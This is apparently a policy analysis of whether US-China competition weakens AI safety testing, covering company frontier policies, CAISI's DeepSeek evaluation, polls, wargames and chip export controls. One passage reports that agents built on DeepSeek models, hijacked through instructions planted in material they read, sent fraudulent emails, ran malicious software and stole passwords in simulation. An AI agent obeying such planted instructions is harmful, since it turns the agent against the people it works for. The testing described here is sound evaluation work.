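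Abiri argues that the idea of a race turns a choice with many reasonable answers into a question of national survival. Announcing a 2025 hearing, Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations." Democrats at the hearing also spoke of winning against China, though Democrats more often argue that well-designed rules can help. Internationally, each government worries that a binding limit will restrain it more than its rival. Abiri notes that the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, an international statement on AI safety, bound its signatories only to meet again.

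Companies made similar arguments when the Trump administration asked for advice on its AI Action Plan in early 2025. OpenAI warned that state rules could undermine national security and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government instead. Google asked for a federal law that would override state laws on frontier models. Anthropic wanted the government to improve its testing of powerful models for security risks, but also to remove regulatory barriers to rapid deployment.

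Abiri argues that the Regulation Sacrifice makes sense only if three assumptions are true:

- A burst of speed produces a lasting lead.
- Safety rules slow developers enough to matter.
- The security gained by being first outweighs the new dangers that haste creates.

Abiri cites Stanford's AI Index against the first assumption. In January 2024 the best American model was 9.3% ahead of the best Chinese one in a popular ranking based on users' preferences. By February 2025 the lead had fallen to 1.7%, although the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure and had attracted nearly 12 times as much private investment in 2024. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. That drop exaggerates the change, because the best American models already scored close to the maximum and had little room to improve. The user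 ranking is better evidence that a lead can shrink quickly.

The evidence against the second assumption is less direct. Abiri argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and can encourage innovation, but acknowledges that much of the research concerns environmental regulation. A developer that must delay a release while testers look for dangerous abilities faces a different burden from a factory that must install a filter. On the third assumption, Abiri argues that rivals soon acquire the same capabilities, so rushing spreads dangers such as AI-assisted biological weapons without providing lasting protection.

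These are good reasons to think the Regulation Sacrifice is a bad trade-off, but they do not establish that fear of China caused anyone to accept it. Companies were citing Chinese competition to oppose regulation long before frontier models existed. In 2018, at a Senate hearing about a privacy scandal at Facebook, Mark Zuckerberg warned that restrictions on facial recognition would make the United States fall behind Chinese competitors. According to Transformer, OpenAI's advice on the Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules. A company that uses China to justify all its proposals probably has other reasons for making them.

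However, an argument can be insincere and still persuade. If a lobbyist who cares only about profit persuades a senator who is afraid of China, fear still influences the senator's vote. The record clearly shows that companies and officials use this fear to oppose safety rules, but not how many votes it has changed, and legislators rarely give only one reason for a vote.

### The government's tests of Chinese models

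The federal government's main AI testing body has changed its emphasis since Trump returned to office. Biden's Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and said that innovators would no longer be limited by standards imposed in the name of national security. The center still tests American models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, under voluntary agreements with developers.

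NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* lists CAISI's new duties as assessing the capabilities of American and adversary AI systems, the adoption of foreign systems, the state of international competition, and possible security flaws and foreign influence. The AI Action Plan gave CAISI the task of evaluating Chinese frontier models and publishing the results.

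CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek, published in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with three American models from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 sets of tests. These included the test of refusals that Anthropic cites, which gave figures of 94% for DeepSeek's most secure model and 8% for the American ones.

CAISI also tested agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks such as reading and sending email. An attacker can hijack an agent by planting instructions in the material it reads. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents based on the American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malicious software and stole passwords.

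These tests assess risk, and anyone choosing a model for a business would want the results. But CAISI also measured whether DeepSeek's models were cheaper, how fast people were adopting them, and how often they repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives. Some of this information is more useful for helping the United States compete than for preventing accidents. Lutnick presented the evaluation as proof that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous.

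The comparison can also make American models look safer than they are. They answered about one in 12 overtly malicious requests, but that rate of 8% seems reassuring beside 94%. A government concerned mainly with safety would have given the American result more attention.

The new duties show that fear of China changed what the government assesses, but not that it reduced the total amount of assessment. CAISI continued to test American models, and in 2025 it found security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI fixed. Rendall and colleagues mention that the government has also dismissed AI and AI safety staff. The dismissals came during a general drive to cut the federal workforce, and a government focused only on beating China would have had good reason to keep its AI experts.

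### What company policies allow

Several American developers have written competition into their frontier safety policies. Three policies from 2025 allow a developer to relax its own protections if others do not adopt similar ones:

- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, covers the case of another developer releasing a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says that "we may adjust our requirements" in response. It promises first to confirm that the risks have really changed, to announce the adjustment, and to check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
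- Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 says that the company's use of its own protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols."
- Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in the versions in force during 2025, considers a competitor that reaches a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection. Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" because its own model would then add little risk. It promises to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to regulate.

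In February 2026, Anthropic went further and dropped its commitment to hold back a model unless it could guarantee adequate protections in advance. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, said that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rival laboratories kept advancing. The new policy provides for delay only if Anthropic's leaders believe both that the company is ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

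None of the three clauses mentions China. A Chinese company could trigger them, and DeepSeek's weak refusals show how that might happen if a future model had more dangerous abilities, but a careless American developer could trigger them too. The clauses also deal mainly with safeguards, such as blocking dangerous requests or protecting a model from theft, rather than with whether to test. OpenAI's clause requires an additional assessment before the company relaxes anything. The three clauses are good evidence that developers expect competition to weaken safety effort, but weak evidence that fear of China in particular reduces risk assessment.

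### Competition among American companies

The best-documented cases of hurried testing involve competition between American companies. OpenAI announced GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The Washington Post later reported that OpenAI had squeezed the main safety tests into about a week to meet the launch date, and that staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI acknowledged that the schedule was stressful for staff but denied cutting corners.

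In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to examine new models, compared with several months for GPT-4. People familiar with the tests blamed competitive pressure, and the newspaper named three American competitors, Meta, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. OpenAI said that automation had made its tests more efficient, which could explain part of the reduction. The report comes closer than anything in the government record to showing that a developer reduced its assessments because of a rival.

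A Chinese company has affected OpenAI's release dates at least once. After DeepSeek's R1 attracted worldwide attention in January 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, welcomed the new competitor and said OpenAI would "pull up some releases." An earlier release leaves less time for testing unless the tests are already finished, but Altman did not say that OpenAI had shortened any. He described DeepSeek as a business competitor, not as a threat to national security. In December 2025, after Google's Gemini beat ChatGPT on important benchmarks, Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI and moved staff and money away from other planned products. Both Chinese and American competitors can therefore make OpenAI hurry, and it had already hurried its tests of GPT-4o eight months before R1.

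UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a recent economic model in which companies can fall into the same kind of trap as rival governments. If one company could convincingly commit to moving more carefully, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them could be better off. The model shows that commercial competition could lead to hurried testing even without a foreign rival, but because it is theoretical, it doesn't measure how much hurried testing competition actually causes.

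Commercial rivalry and fear of China can also combine to reduce testing. A federal law could require all American developers to run the same tests, so that none lost customers to another by being careful. The usual objection is that such a law would not bind Chinese developers. On this reading, competition with other American companies gives a developer the reason to shorten a test, and fear of China helps prevent the law that would stop it. This explanation fits the record better than the idea that engineers cancel tests because they are afraid of China. However, it assumes that the China argument changed the outcome in Congress, which is plausible but hard to prove.

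### Polls and experiments on the race argument

Few experiments have tested how the idea of a race affects people's views on safety. Most of the evidence comes from polls, which measure opinion at one moment and usually can't separate the effect of respondents' beliefs about China from that of their other beliefs.

Americans generally prefer AI safety rules even when a pollster mentions the risk of falling behind China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz) reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters surveyed by the polling company Change Research in April 2026 preferred stricter rules even if the lead in AI might pass to China. Still, most voters in the company's March 2025 survey wanted the United States to keep its lead and to slow China down. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in June, and 43% said it was extremely or very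 important for the United States to lead in AI.

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that 65% of 1,007 likely voters wanted the government to review the most capable models, while 22% wanted the review to be voluntary. Only 16% wanted to bar states from regulating AI. The institute studies the dangers of advanced AI and polled volunteers from online panels, so its exact figures are somewhat uncertain. But the result fits a 2024 poll in TIME, in which 50% of voters chose enforced safety limits and testing, and 23% chose racing to outpace China.

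*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment in which people in seven countries, including the United States and China, chose between packages of AI rules. The features of each package varied at random, which let the researchers estimate how much each feature mattered. People in every country preferred rules that put safety ahead of innovation, and on average they preferred international regulation to national regulation. If American or Chinese officials are giving up safety for speed, they do not seem to be following public opinion.

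The race argument can still change some minds. America's New Majority Project, which is associated with former Republican House Speaker Newt Gingrich, polled Americans on the same question before and after raising the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI.

| Preferred US policy | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit rapid AI development | 66% | 50% | −16 points |
| Develop AI as quickly as possible | 19% | 33% | +14 points |

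This poll is the most direct evidence that fear of China reduces support for caution, and the shift is large. But every respondent heard the argument about China, so there was no comparison group. Some may have changed their answers because they guessed what the pollster wanted, or because being asked the same question twice suggested they should reconsider. The poll also presented only one side of the argument, and more respondents still favored limits than speed after hearing it.

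An earlier experiment did use comparison groups. Researchers at GovAI, then part of Oxford University, randomly assigned 2,000 Americans to four groups, according to GovAI's *Appendix C*. All four groups read that an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. The first group read nothing more. The second also read that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead, the third read that the race could cause a catastrophic war, and the fourth read a similar warning that appealed to common humanity.

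GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports that the nationalist message about staying ahead did little to change people's views. Only the third group's warning about war had a clear effect, cutting agreement with more military spending on AI by 27%. Every group had already read about an arms race, which may be why the nationalist message failed and means the experiment can't isolate the effect of the race idea. Its questions also covered military spending and cooperation with China, not safety tests.

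Legislators have more influence on policy than the average voter. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff emailed US state legislators about AI, choosing at random which version each received (*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, 2023). They emailed about 7,300 legislators, according to their later article, *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024). Some emails told a story, for example about competition with China or about a man whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Others gave expert information, and the comparison group received only basic facts about the organization that sent the emails.

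In Schiff and Schiff's experiment on legislators, stories raised engagement by 34% over the comparison group and expert information raised it by 28%. Emails about the economy and competition between countries attracted no more interest than emails about ethics and social harm, which counts against the idea that talk of China automatically displaces other concerns. But the experiment measured whether legislators clicked a link or signed up for an online seminar, which is weak evidence of how they vote. It also took place a year before ChatGPT's release, when the fear of losing an AI race was less common.

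### Laboratory races and wargames

Researchers have also used artificial races to test whether people compromise on safety. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of anonymous participants played rival companies for at least five rounds, and ten on average. In each round, players chose whether to develop their technology safely or unsafely. The player who had made more progress after the last round won technological supremacy.

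In the game, falling behind pushed players toward unsafe development. This matches the models in which the laggard takes the greatest risks, and it is some evidence against the view that a wide American lead would make the whole race safer. But the players represented companies, so the result applies at least as well to OpenAI and Google as to the United States and China. A participant in a short game also has much less to lose than a developer whose model could cause a real disaster.

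*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games of a wargame called Intelligence Rising, played between September 2020 and July 2024 for almost 200 hours in total. Players usually form four teams, two representing governments and two representing technology companies. Each turn, every team chooses two policy actions and decides what AI research to pursue, without knowing what the others have chosen. Teams can keep their actions secret. If a team builds the most advanced AI in the game, a dice roll helps determine whether that AI is safe.

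In these games, companies generally emphasized safety to governments but often gave it low priority in their decisions. Some secretly broke agreements they had signed to wait for safety research. In most games, governments competed by funding or supporting companies, and in a large minority they took direct control. American government teams tended to focus on competition with China while company teams focused on speed, so neither gave safety enough attention. Chinese teams sometimes responded with military force, especially when two American companies were racing each other and neglecting safety.

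The games therefore suggest that commercial and international rivalry can reinforce each other, but they are weak evidence of how often this would happen in reality. Gruetzemacher and colleagues based their findings on the recollections of three facilitators, who also helped design the game and write the paper. The facilitators had filled in a record for only 17 of the 43 games. They had designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, so it is unsurprising that companies did. There was no version without China for comparison.

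At least 39 of the games included people who worked on AI or were training to, and many players already knew about its dangers. The neglect of safety is more striking because these players had more reason than most people to take it seriously. But players may also take risks in a game because they find a crisis more interesting than a careful delay.

No published experiment appears to have measured how fear of a foreign rival changes the tests a real developer or regulator runs. Existing studies show that the China argument can sway some voters and that competitors take risks when they fall behind. Applying either result to a decision at OpenAI or in the White House requires a large assumption that the decision-makers there behave like those voters or competitors.

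### When fear leads to more caution

Fear of China has also led Washington to restrict American AI. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reports that the Trump administration pressed Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models worldwide after a hacking incident linked to China. Pressing a leading American company to withdraw its best products suggests that the administration cared about more than speed. The administration and American companies were also discussing voluntary safety standards for new models.

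This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that fear of China always leads governments to allow more. But the government acted to keep a powerful tool away from hackers, and it did so after the models were in use. Such a restriction can make AI safer without anyone finding out whether the model might escape human control. Fear of a foreign enemy seems to encourage some kinds of caution, such as security against theft and limits on access, more than others.

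Congress is also considering compulsory testing of AI models despite the rivalry with China. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals to regulate frontier AI: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None is law, and arguments about competition with China may yet help defeat them.

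Meanwhile, developers have let outsiders examine their work more closely. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff members of METR, an independent organization that tests AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. The following month OpenAI announced that four outside groups, including METR, would assess its work from inside the company. Both developers can end these voluntary arrangements and can remove some confidential information from what the evaluators publish. Even so, outside evaluators now have much more access than they did in 2024, when fear of Chinese AI was already common in Washington.

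These developments do not rule out displacement, because testing might have grown faster without the rivalry. Tests can also become less adequate even as their number grows, if models improve faster than the methods for testing them. But anyone who claims that fear of China has reduced risk assessment overall has to explain why there is now more of it.

### Chinese developers

China's best-known example of a weakened testing rule comes from 2023, when the government wrote its first rules for generative AI. Abiri reports that the draft would have required all services to get a license before release and made developers ensure that their models' output was true. The final version dropped both requirements but kept security assessments for some services, algorithm registration, and the duty to follow "core socialist values."

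Abiri suggests that competition with other countries helped shape these changes, and cites the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, who argues that China's lenient approach may give its companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones. The changes also have simpler explanations. No developer could guarantee a language model would always be truthful, and Beijing wanted a new industry to grow. Chinese officials debate such rules in private, so researchers have to infer their motives from speeches and successive drafts.

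In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments that included testing their models for dangers. DeepSeek later published safety tests of R1 in a Nature paper, eight months after releasing the model. It may have run the tests earlier, but users could download and modify R1 before seeing the results.

No Chinese developer is publicly known to have cancelled or shortened a test because of American competition, but this is weak evidence that none has, since Chinese developers publish little about their tests. The reports about OpenAI's hurried tests depended on employees and testers willing to talk to journalists. An engineer in Beijing or Hangzhou would take a greater risk by doing the same, so a similar decision at a Chinese company could easily remain secret.

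## Do chip controls slow China, and would a lead be spent on safety?

Supporters of chip controls say that a longer lead over China will give American developers time to test their models properly. This requires the controls to slow Chinese developers, and American companies or officials to use the extra time for safety. There is fairly good evidence of a slowdown, though nobody can say how large it is, and much less evidence that anyone would use the time for safety.

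### How many AI chips China can make

In its *2028* paper, Anthropic states that Huawei will produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. The figures match those in McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations that argues against selling China the H200. McGuire multiplied the performance of each chip, taken from the two companies' published plans, by the number they were likely to make. The 4% and 2% come from a scenario deliberately generous to Huawei, in which it makes 2 million AI chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. McGuire's median scenario has half as many chips and gives Huawei under 3% in 2026 and 1% in 2027. Anthropic does not mention that it is quoting the generous scenario, so it may be understating the gap.

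McGuire favors export controls, so a separate estimate is useful. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, based its estimate on the supply of high-bandwidth memory, currently the main limit on Huawei's production. It expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 H100s. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips would equal 23 million H100s. Huawei's total is again just under 4% of Nvidia's, and no more than 6% even at the edge of Epoch's range of uncertainty.

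About a third of those Huawei chips depend on foreign memory that Chinese companies stockpiled before the December 2024 controls or smuggled in later. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out this year. If Huawei then used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Smuggling ten times as much memory as Chinese factories supply to Huawei would raise that to only about 11%.

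The gap is smaller on other measures. When chips are used to answer users' questions, memory speed can matter more than calculating speed. Measured by memory speed, Huawei's output using Chinese-made memory would rise from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028. Huawei also made only about half of the Chinese AI chips sold in China in 2025, according to Chan's testimony, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026). In the US, Google and Amazon design large numbers of their own AI chips.

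China also has far more chips than its factories could have supplied. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), estimated that by the end of 2025 China would have 4.6 million AI chips and the United States 14.3 million, about three times as many. American chips are also better on average. The paper argues that these totals matter less than whether China can gather enough chips in one place for a leading developer to use.

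A single enforcement failure can give China a large amount of computing power. TSMC made about 3 million chip dies for Huawei through a Chinese proxy company, according to RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025). Together, the dies provide roughly the computing power of a million H100s, more than Epoch expects from Huawei's entire output in 2026.

### How far behind Chinese models are

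Chinese models trail American ones by much less than the difference in chip production would suggest. CAISI, the US government's testing center, compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with the best American models on a range of tests. Epoch AI has tracked the best models from both countries since 2023 and separately compared open models with closed ones. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes results from the UK AI Security Institute's (UK AISI) tests of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks.

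| Comparison | Source | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier, April 2026 | CAISI | About 8 months |
| Best Chinese and best American models since 2023 | Epoch AI | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Best open and best closed models since January 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months on average |
| Two Chinese open models and closed frontier models, cyber tests, 2026 | UK AISI, quoted by Clark | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025 |

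Some of the disagreement comes from how analysts measure the lag. Companies release models at irregular intervals, so a Chinese model rarely matches an American one exactly. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that an analyst can count from the American model just above the Chinese one, count from the one just below, or fit a smooth line through all the results. In the British tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro fell between GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5, released in November. As of April 2026, when CAISI tested it, the lag was eight months counting from GPT-5 and five counting from Claude Opus 4.5.

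Gaps in test scores are even harder to interpret. In April, Caixin Global (2026) reported a gap of 2.7% between the best American and Chinese models, citing Stanford's AI Index. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 9% in May and 6% in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) described a gap of about 3% as the lowest on record. These numbers can't all come from the same scale, and none of them measures how many months China needs to catch up.

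The lag also depends on the task. Kimi K3, released in July 2026 by the Beijing developer Moonshot, beat the best public American models at front-end coding, which covers the parts of a website that users see. The next day Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later the British and American institutes published a joint test, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. In 41 attempts at exploiting known flaws, it never gained full control of the target program, while the American models did so in about 20. The tests were preliminary and covered only cyberattacks, but they showed that the American lead was still substantial in an ability that worries officials more than website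 design does.

By a rough calculation, a large shortage of chips can produce a lag of only months. McGuire reports that the compute used to train frontier models has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018. Parrack estimates that a top American company has 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. If both put the same share of it into their largest model, the Chinese company could now match the training run its American competitor did about ten months ago. Most measured lags are somewhat shorter, so Chinese developers seem to make up part of the difference in other ways.

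### Smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation

Smuggling is the best-known of these ways, but it may not be the largest. When RAND published its analysis in May 2025, estimates of the number of smuggled AI chips were typically in the tens of thousands. The criminal cases since then involve billions of dollars' worth of equipment, so the number could be much higher now, but no reliable count exists.

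Chinese companies also rent American chips abroad, which the controls did not cover until November 2026. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models this way. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed people who say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from 6 months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas compute.

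If each new Moonshot model is four months behind at release and releases are six months apart, Moonshot's lag grows to ten months before the next release and averages seven. If releases are 12 months apart, the lag grows to 16 months and averages ten. China's overall lag would grow less, because another Chinese company could release a strong model in the meantime. Moonshot's expectation is also only a forecast.

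Distillation is harder to measure. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model. AI researchers replied that there was no evidence for this (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). The Decoder, a technology news site, thinks the poor cyber results of Moonshot's Kimi K3 support the accusation. A model trained on another model's answers would learn little about hacking if the other model refused to help with it. But a model trained without distillation and with less compute might show the same weakness.

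The clearest sign that distillation matters is a delay at Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, which planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. One person familiar with the matter told The Business Times that better American safeguards against distillation were part of the reason it was late. If so, some of the slowdown comes from measures taken by American AI companies rather than from chip controls. Chan thinks distillation can improve a model only so far and doesn't fully explain China's progress, because Chinese developers publish new methods that American researchers recognize as real advances.

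### Shortage and substitutes

Chinese developers say they are short of chips. According to McGuire, DeepSeek has repeatedly named compute as its biggest constraint, most recently in a technical paper from December 2025. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying restricted American chips "huge, really huge." Executives who want to buy more chips have a reason to exaggerate, but DeepSeek's failed attempt to train a model on Huawei's chips supports their claim. According to Epoch, DeepSeek couldn't complete a training run for the model, R2, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

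The same shortage has pushed Chinese companies to get more out of each chip. Many of their models use a "mixture of experts" design, which activates only some of the model's parameters for each word. DeepSeek has also found a way for a model to keep track of long texts with less computation, and Z.AI has adopted it. While GLM-5.5 was late, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has a quarter as many parameters, and said that a new design let it match models several times its size. American companies use similar methods and can read the Chinese papers, so a more efficient method helps China most before American companies copy it.

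The controls have also given Huawei customers. Before 2023 Nvidia had at least 90% of China's market for AI chips, but Chinese chips made up nearly 41% of it in 2025, according to Chan. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) reports that Huawei expects its revenue from AI chips to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026. The government is also funding Chinese makers of chipmaking machines, and its new Five-Year Plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to break through the controls. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype extreme-ultraviolet machine, although commercial production is probably years away.

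Epoch thinks these customers could help Huawei improve its software, much as Nvidia's customers helped improve CUDA. This process has only just begun, and Chinese developers still choose Nvidia when they can.

China's government has chosen to accept some of the shortage. McGuire calculated that 3 million H200s would give China more computing power in 2026 than its own factories could make in any year before 2028 or 2029. China had already been rejecting the weaker H20, which McGuire thought was almost certainly a tactic to get better chips. But Chinese companies still bought few H200s after Washington approved them. That makes McGuire's explanation less likely and suggests that Beijing is willing to delay its AI developers to build up its chipmakers.

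### What would have happened without the controls

Judging how much the controls slow China requires knowing how it would have developed without them. China founded SMIC in 2000, and in 2014 it announced a plan to lead the world in every major part of the chip industry by 2030, so much of the money now going to Chinese chipmakers might have gone to them anyway. Chan says American restrictions made the effort more urgent, but nobody can precisely separate their effect from that of China's earlier plans. Epoch's measurements of the lag don't help, because they begin in 2023, after the first rules.

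The effects of the controls also depend on what they cover. Bans on selling AI chips leave Chinese developers short of compute but also push them to buy from Huawei. Bans on selling chipmaking machines and high-bandwidth memory limit what Huawei can supply. Most of the evidence that Huawei can't catch up this decade is about machines and memory, while most of the evidence that the controls help Huawei is about chips. It is therefore consistent to support selling China some AI chips but not the machines to make them. MacCarthy's argument that controls only encourage self-sufficiency is much stronger against the ban on chips than the ban on machines.

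Most analysts who have weighed both effects expect a delay rather than a permanent barrier. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* concludes that controls can "at best slow and disrupt" China's efforts. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, agree that the controls have slowed China's progress but think they only postpone its development of very powerful AI. Chan adds that the controls may speed up Chinese chipmaking in the longer run. A temporary delay could still be valuable if the most dangerous period of AI development comes within a few years, as Amodei expects. But if that period comes in the late 2030s, the controls may have given China a stronger chip industry by then.

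### Who could use a lead

The Commerce Department enforces the chip controls, but it can't make an American developer use the resulting lead for testing. CAISI's tests are voluntary, and neither California's SB 53 nor any federal law requires a developer to wait for a particular test result before releasing a model.

A company can delay a model without a law requiring it, but its lead over American competitors may matter more to it than its lead over China. A company eight months ahead of DeepSeek may be only weeks ahead of OpenAI or Google. Anthropic's policy reflects this, since being ahead is now one of its conditions for delaying a model. Several companies that agreed to hold back their products could be sued under antitrust law, which forbids many agreements that limit competition.

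Congress could solve this problem by making all American developers wait, as Amodei has proposed. But the chip measures in the defense bill, which cover exports but not testing, are much closer to becoming law than any bill on frontier AI. So Congress may well extend the American lead before it requires anyone to use it for safety.

### What developers have done while ahead

AI companies have sometimes held back a model while they were ahead. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that wrote unusually convincing text, but withheld the full version because it feared misuse. It released the full version nine months later, after releasing smaller ones and finding no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, when Chinese developers had nothing comparable, and spent more than six months testing it and making it safer before releasing it in March 2023.

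Anthropic waited longer to release the first version of Claude. It trained the model in spring 2022, used it for safety research, and released it in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. This is probably the best example of a company using a lead for safety, and it also shows how a competitor's release can end such restraint. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in the meantime, so holding Claude back no longer kept much new capability from the public. Google had also been reluctant to let the public use its chatbot LaMDA. After ChatGPT appeared, The New York Times reported that Google planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept when releasing AI products.

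The more recent delays are shorter or more limited. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed an open model to run more safety tests and released it about three weeks later. Chinese companies were ahead in open models at the time, so a developer can be careful even when it is behind. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, which kept a dangerous tool away from most hackers for a while, but limiting access to a model does not slow work on the next one. Anthropic's new 14-day wait does slow that work, though only briefly. The US government's restrictions on Fable 5 lasted only weeks and were meant to keep the model from foreigners, not to allow more testing.

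Developers waited longest to release models between 2019 and early 2023, when American companies were furthest ahead and had few competitors. By 2025 the lead over China was smaller, and OpenAI was reportedly giving some testers only days to evaluate its models. This pattern is consistent with a lead encouraging caution, but competition among American companies also became much fiercer after ChatGPT, and the companies that ended the earlier restraint were American. The history is therefore better evidence that developers wait when they have no close competitors than that a longer lead over China would make them wait now.

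### What a 90-day wait would cost

Suppose a law made every American developer wait 90 days, the longest wait Amodei has suggested, before using a much stronger model to build the next one. Suppose also that Chinese developers did not wait and started eight months behind, the gap CAISI estimated for DeepSeek V4 Pro. If American progress stopped completely during the wait, the lead would shrink to five months. If the lead were only three months to begin with, the wait would eliminate it.

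A wait of this kind would probably delay research by less than its full length, because researchers could keep working with their older models. If the new model would have doubled their speed, a 90-day wait would delay them by 45 days, since they would spend 90 days on work that could have taken 45.

| Lead before the wait | Lead left if all progress stops | Lead left if the new model would have doubled research speed |
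|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 5 months | 6.5 months |
| 3 months | None | 1.5 months |

Waiting delays research more as AI becomes more useful for it. If the new model would have made research ten times as fast, the 90-day wait would set research back by 81 days. The delay would then be greatest when mistakes could be most dangerous.

Distillation can change these results. If a company sells access to its new model during the 90 days, Chinese developers can train on the model's outputs while the company itself is not allowed to use the model for research. Keeping the model private would prevent this training, so the wait could then slow China down as well.

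Officials would also have to decide without knowing exactly how long the lead was. If they thought it was eight months but it was really four, a complete stop of 90 days would leave one month instead of five. A second stop would then put American developers behind unless China had agreed to stop too.

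## What Washington and Beijing have agreed on AI risk

Since 2024 the United States and China have agreed to discuss AI's risks, to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and, by the American account, to keep humans involved in military decisions. The two governments often describe these agreements differently. They have no agreement to slow AI development.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

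Officials from both countries held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, six months after Biden and Xi agreed to start them. MacCarthy and Schonander think the delegations were badly matched. Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led a team of American technical experts, while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. The discussion drifted from AI's risks to politics and trade. Afterward the White House said it had raised China's misuse of AI, and Beijing said it had objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI. The two countries held no second round before Biden left office.

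At a summit in Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi each declared that any decision to launch nuclear weapons must stay under "human control." The United States had already adopted that policy on its own in 2022. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither president made his restraint depend on the other's. The governments negotiated only when and how to announce these commitments.

### Beijing and New York, 2026

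MacCarthy and Schonander trace the revival of talks to Anthropic's announcement of its Mythos model in April 2026. The group of partners with access grew to 150 organizations in 15 countries. None of the first partners was Chinese, and Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

When Trump met Xi in Beijing in May, they agreed to start a new dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices for keeping powerful models away from nonstate actors. China's Foreign Ministry confirmed an "intergovernmental dialogue," a much vaguer description. The presidents signed nothing on AI, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026).

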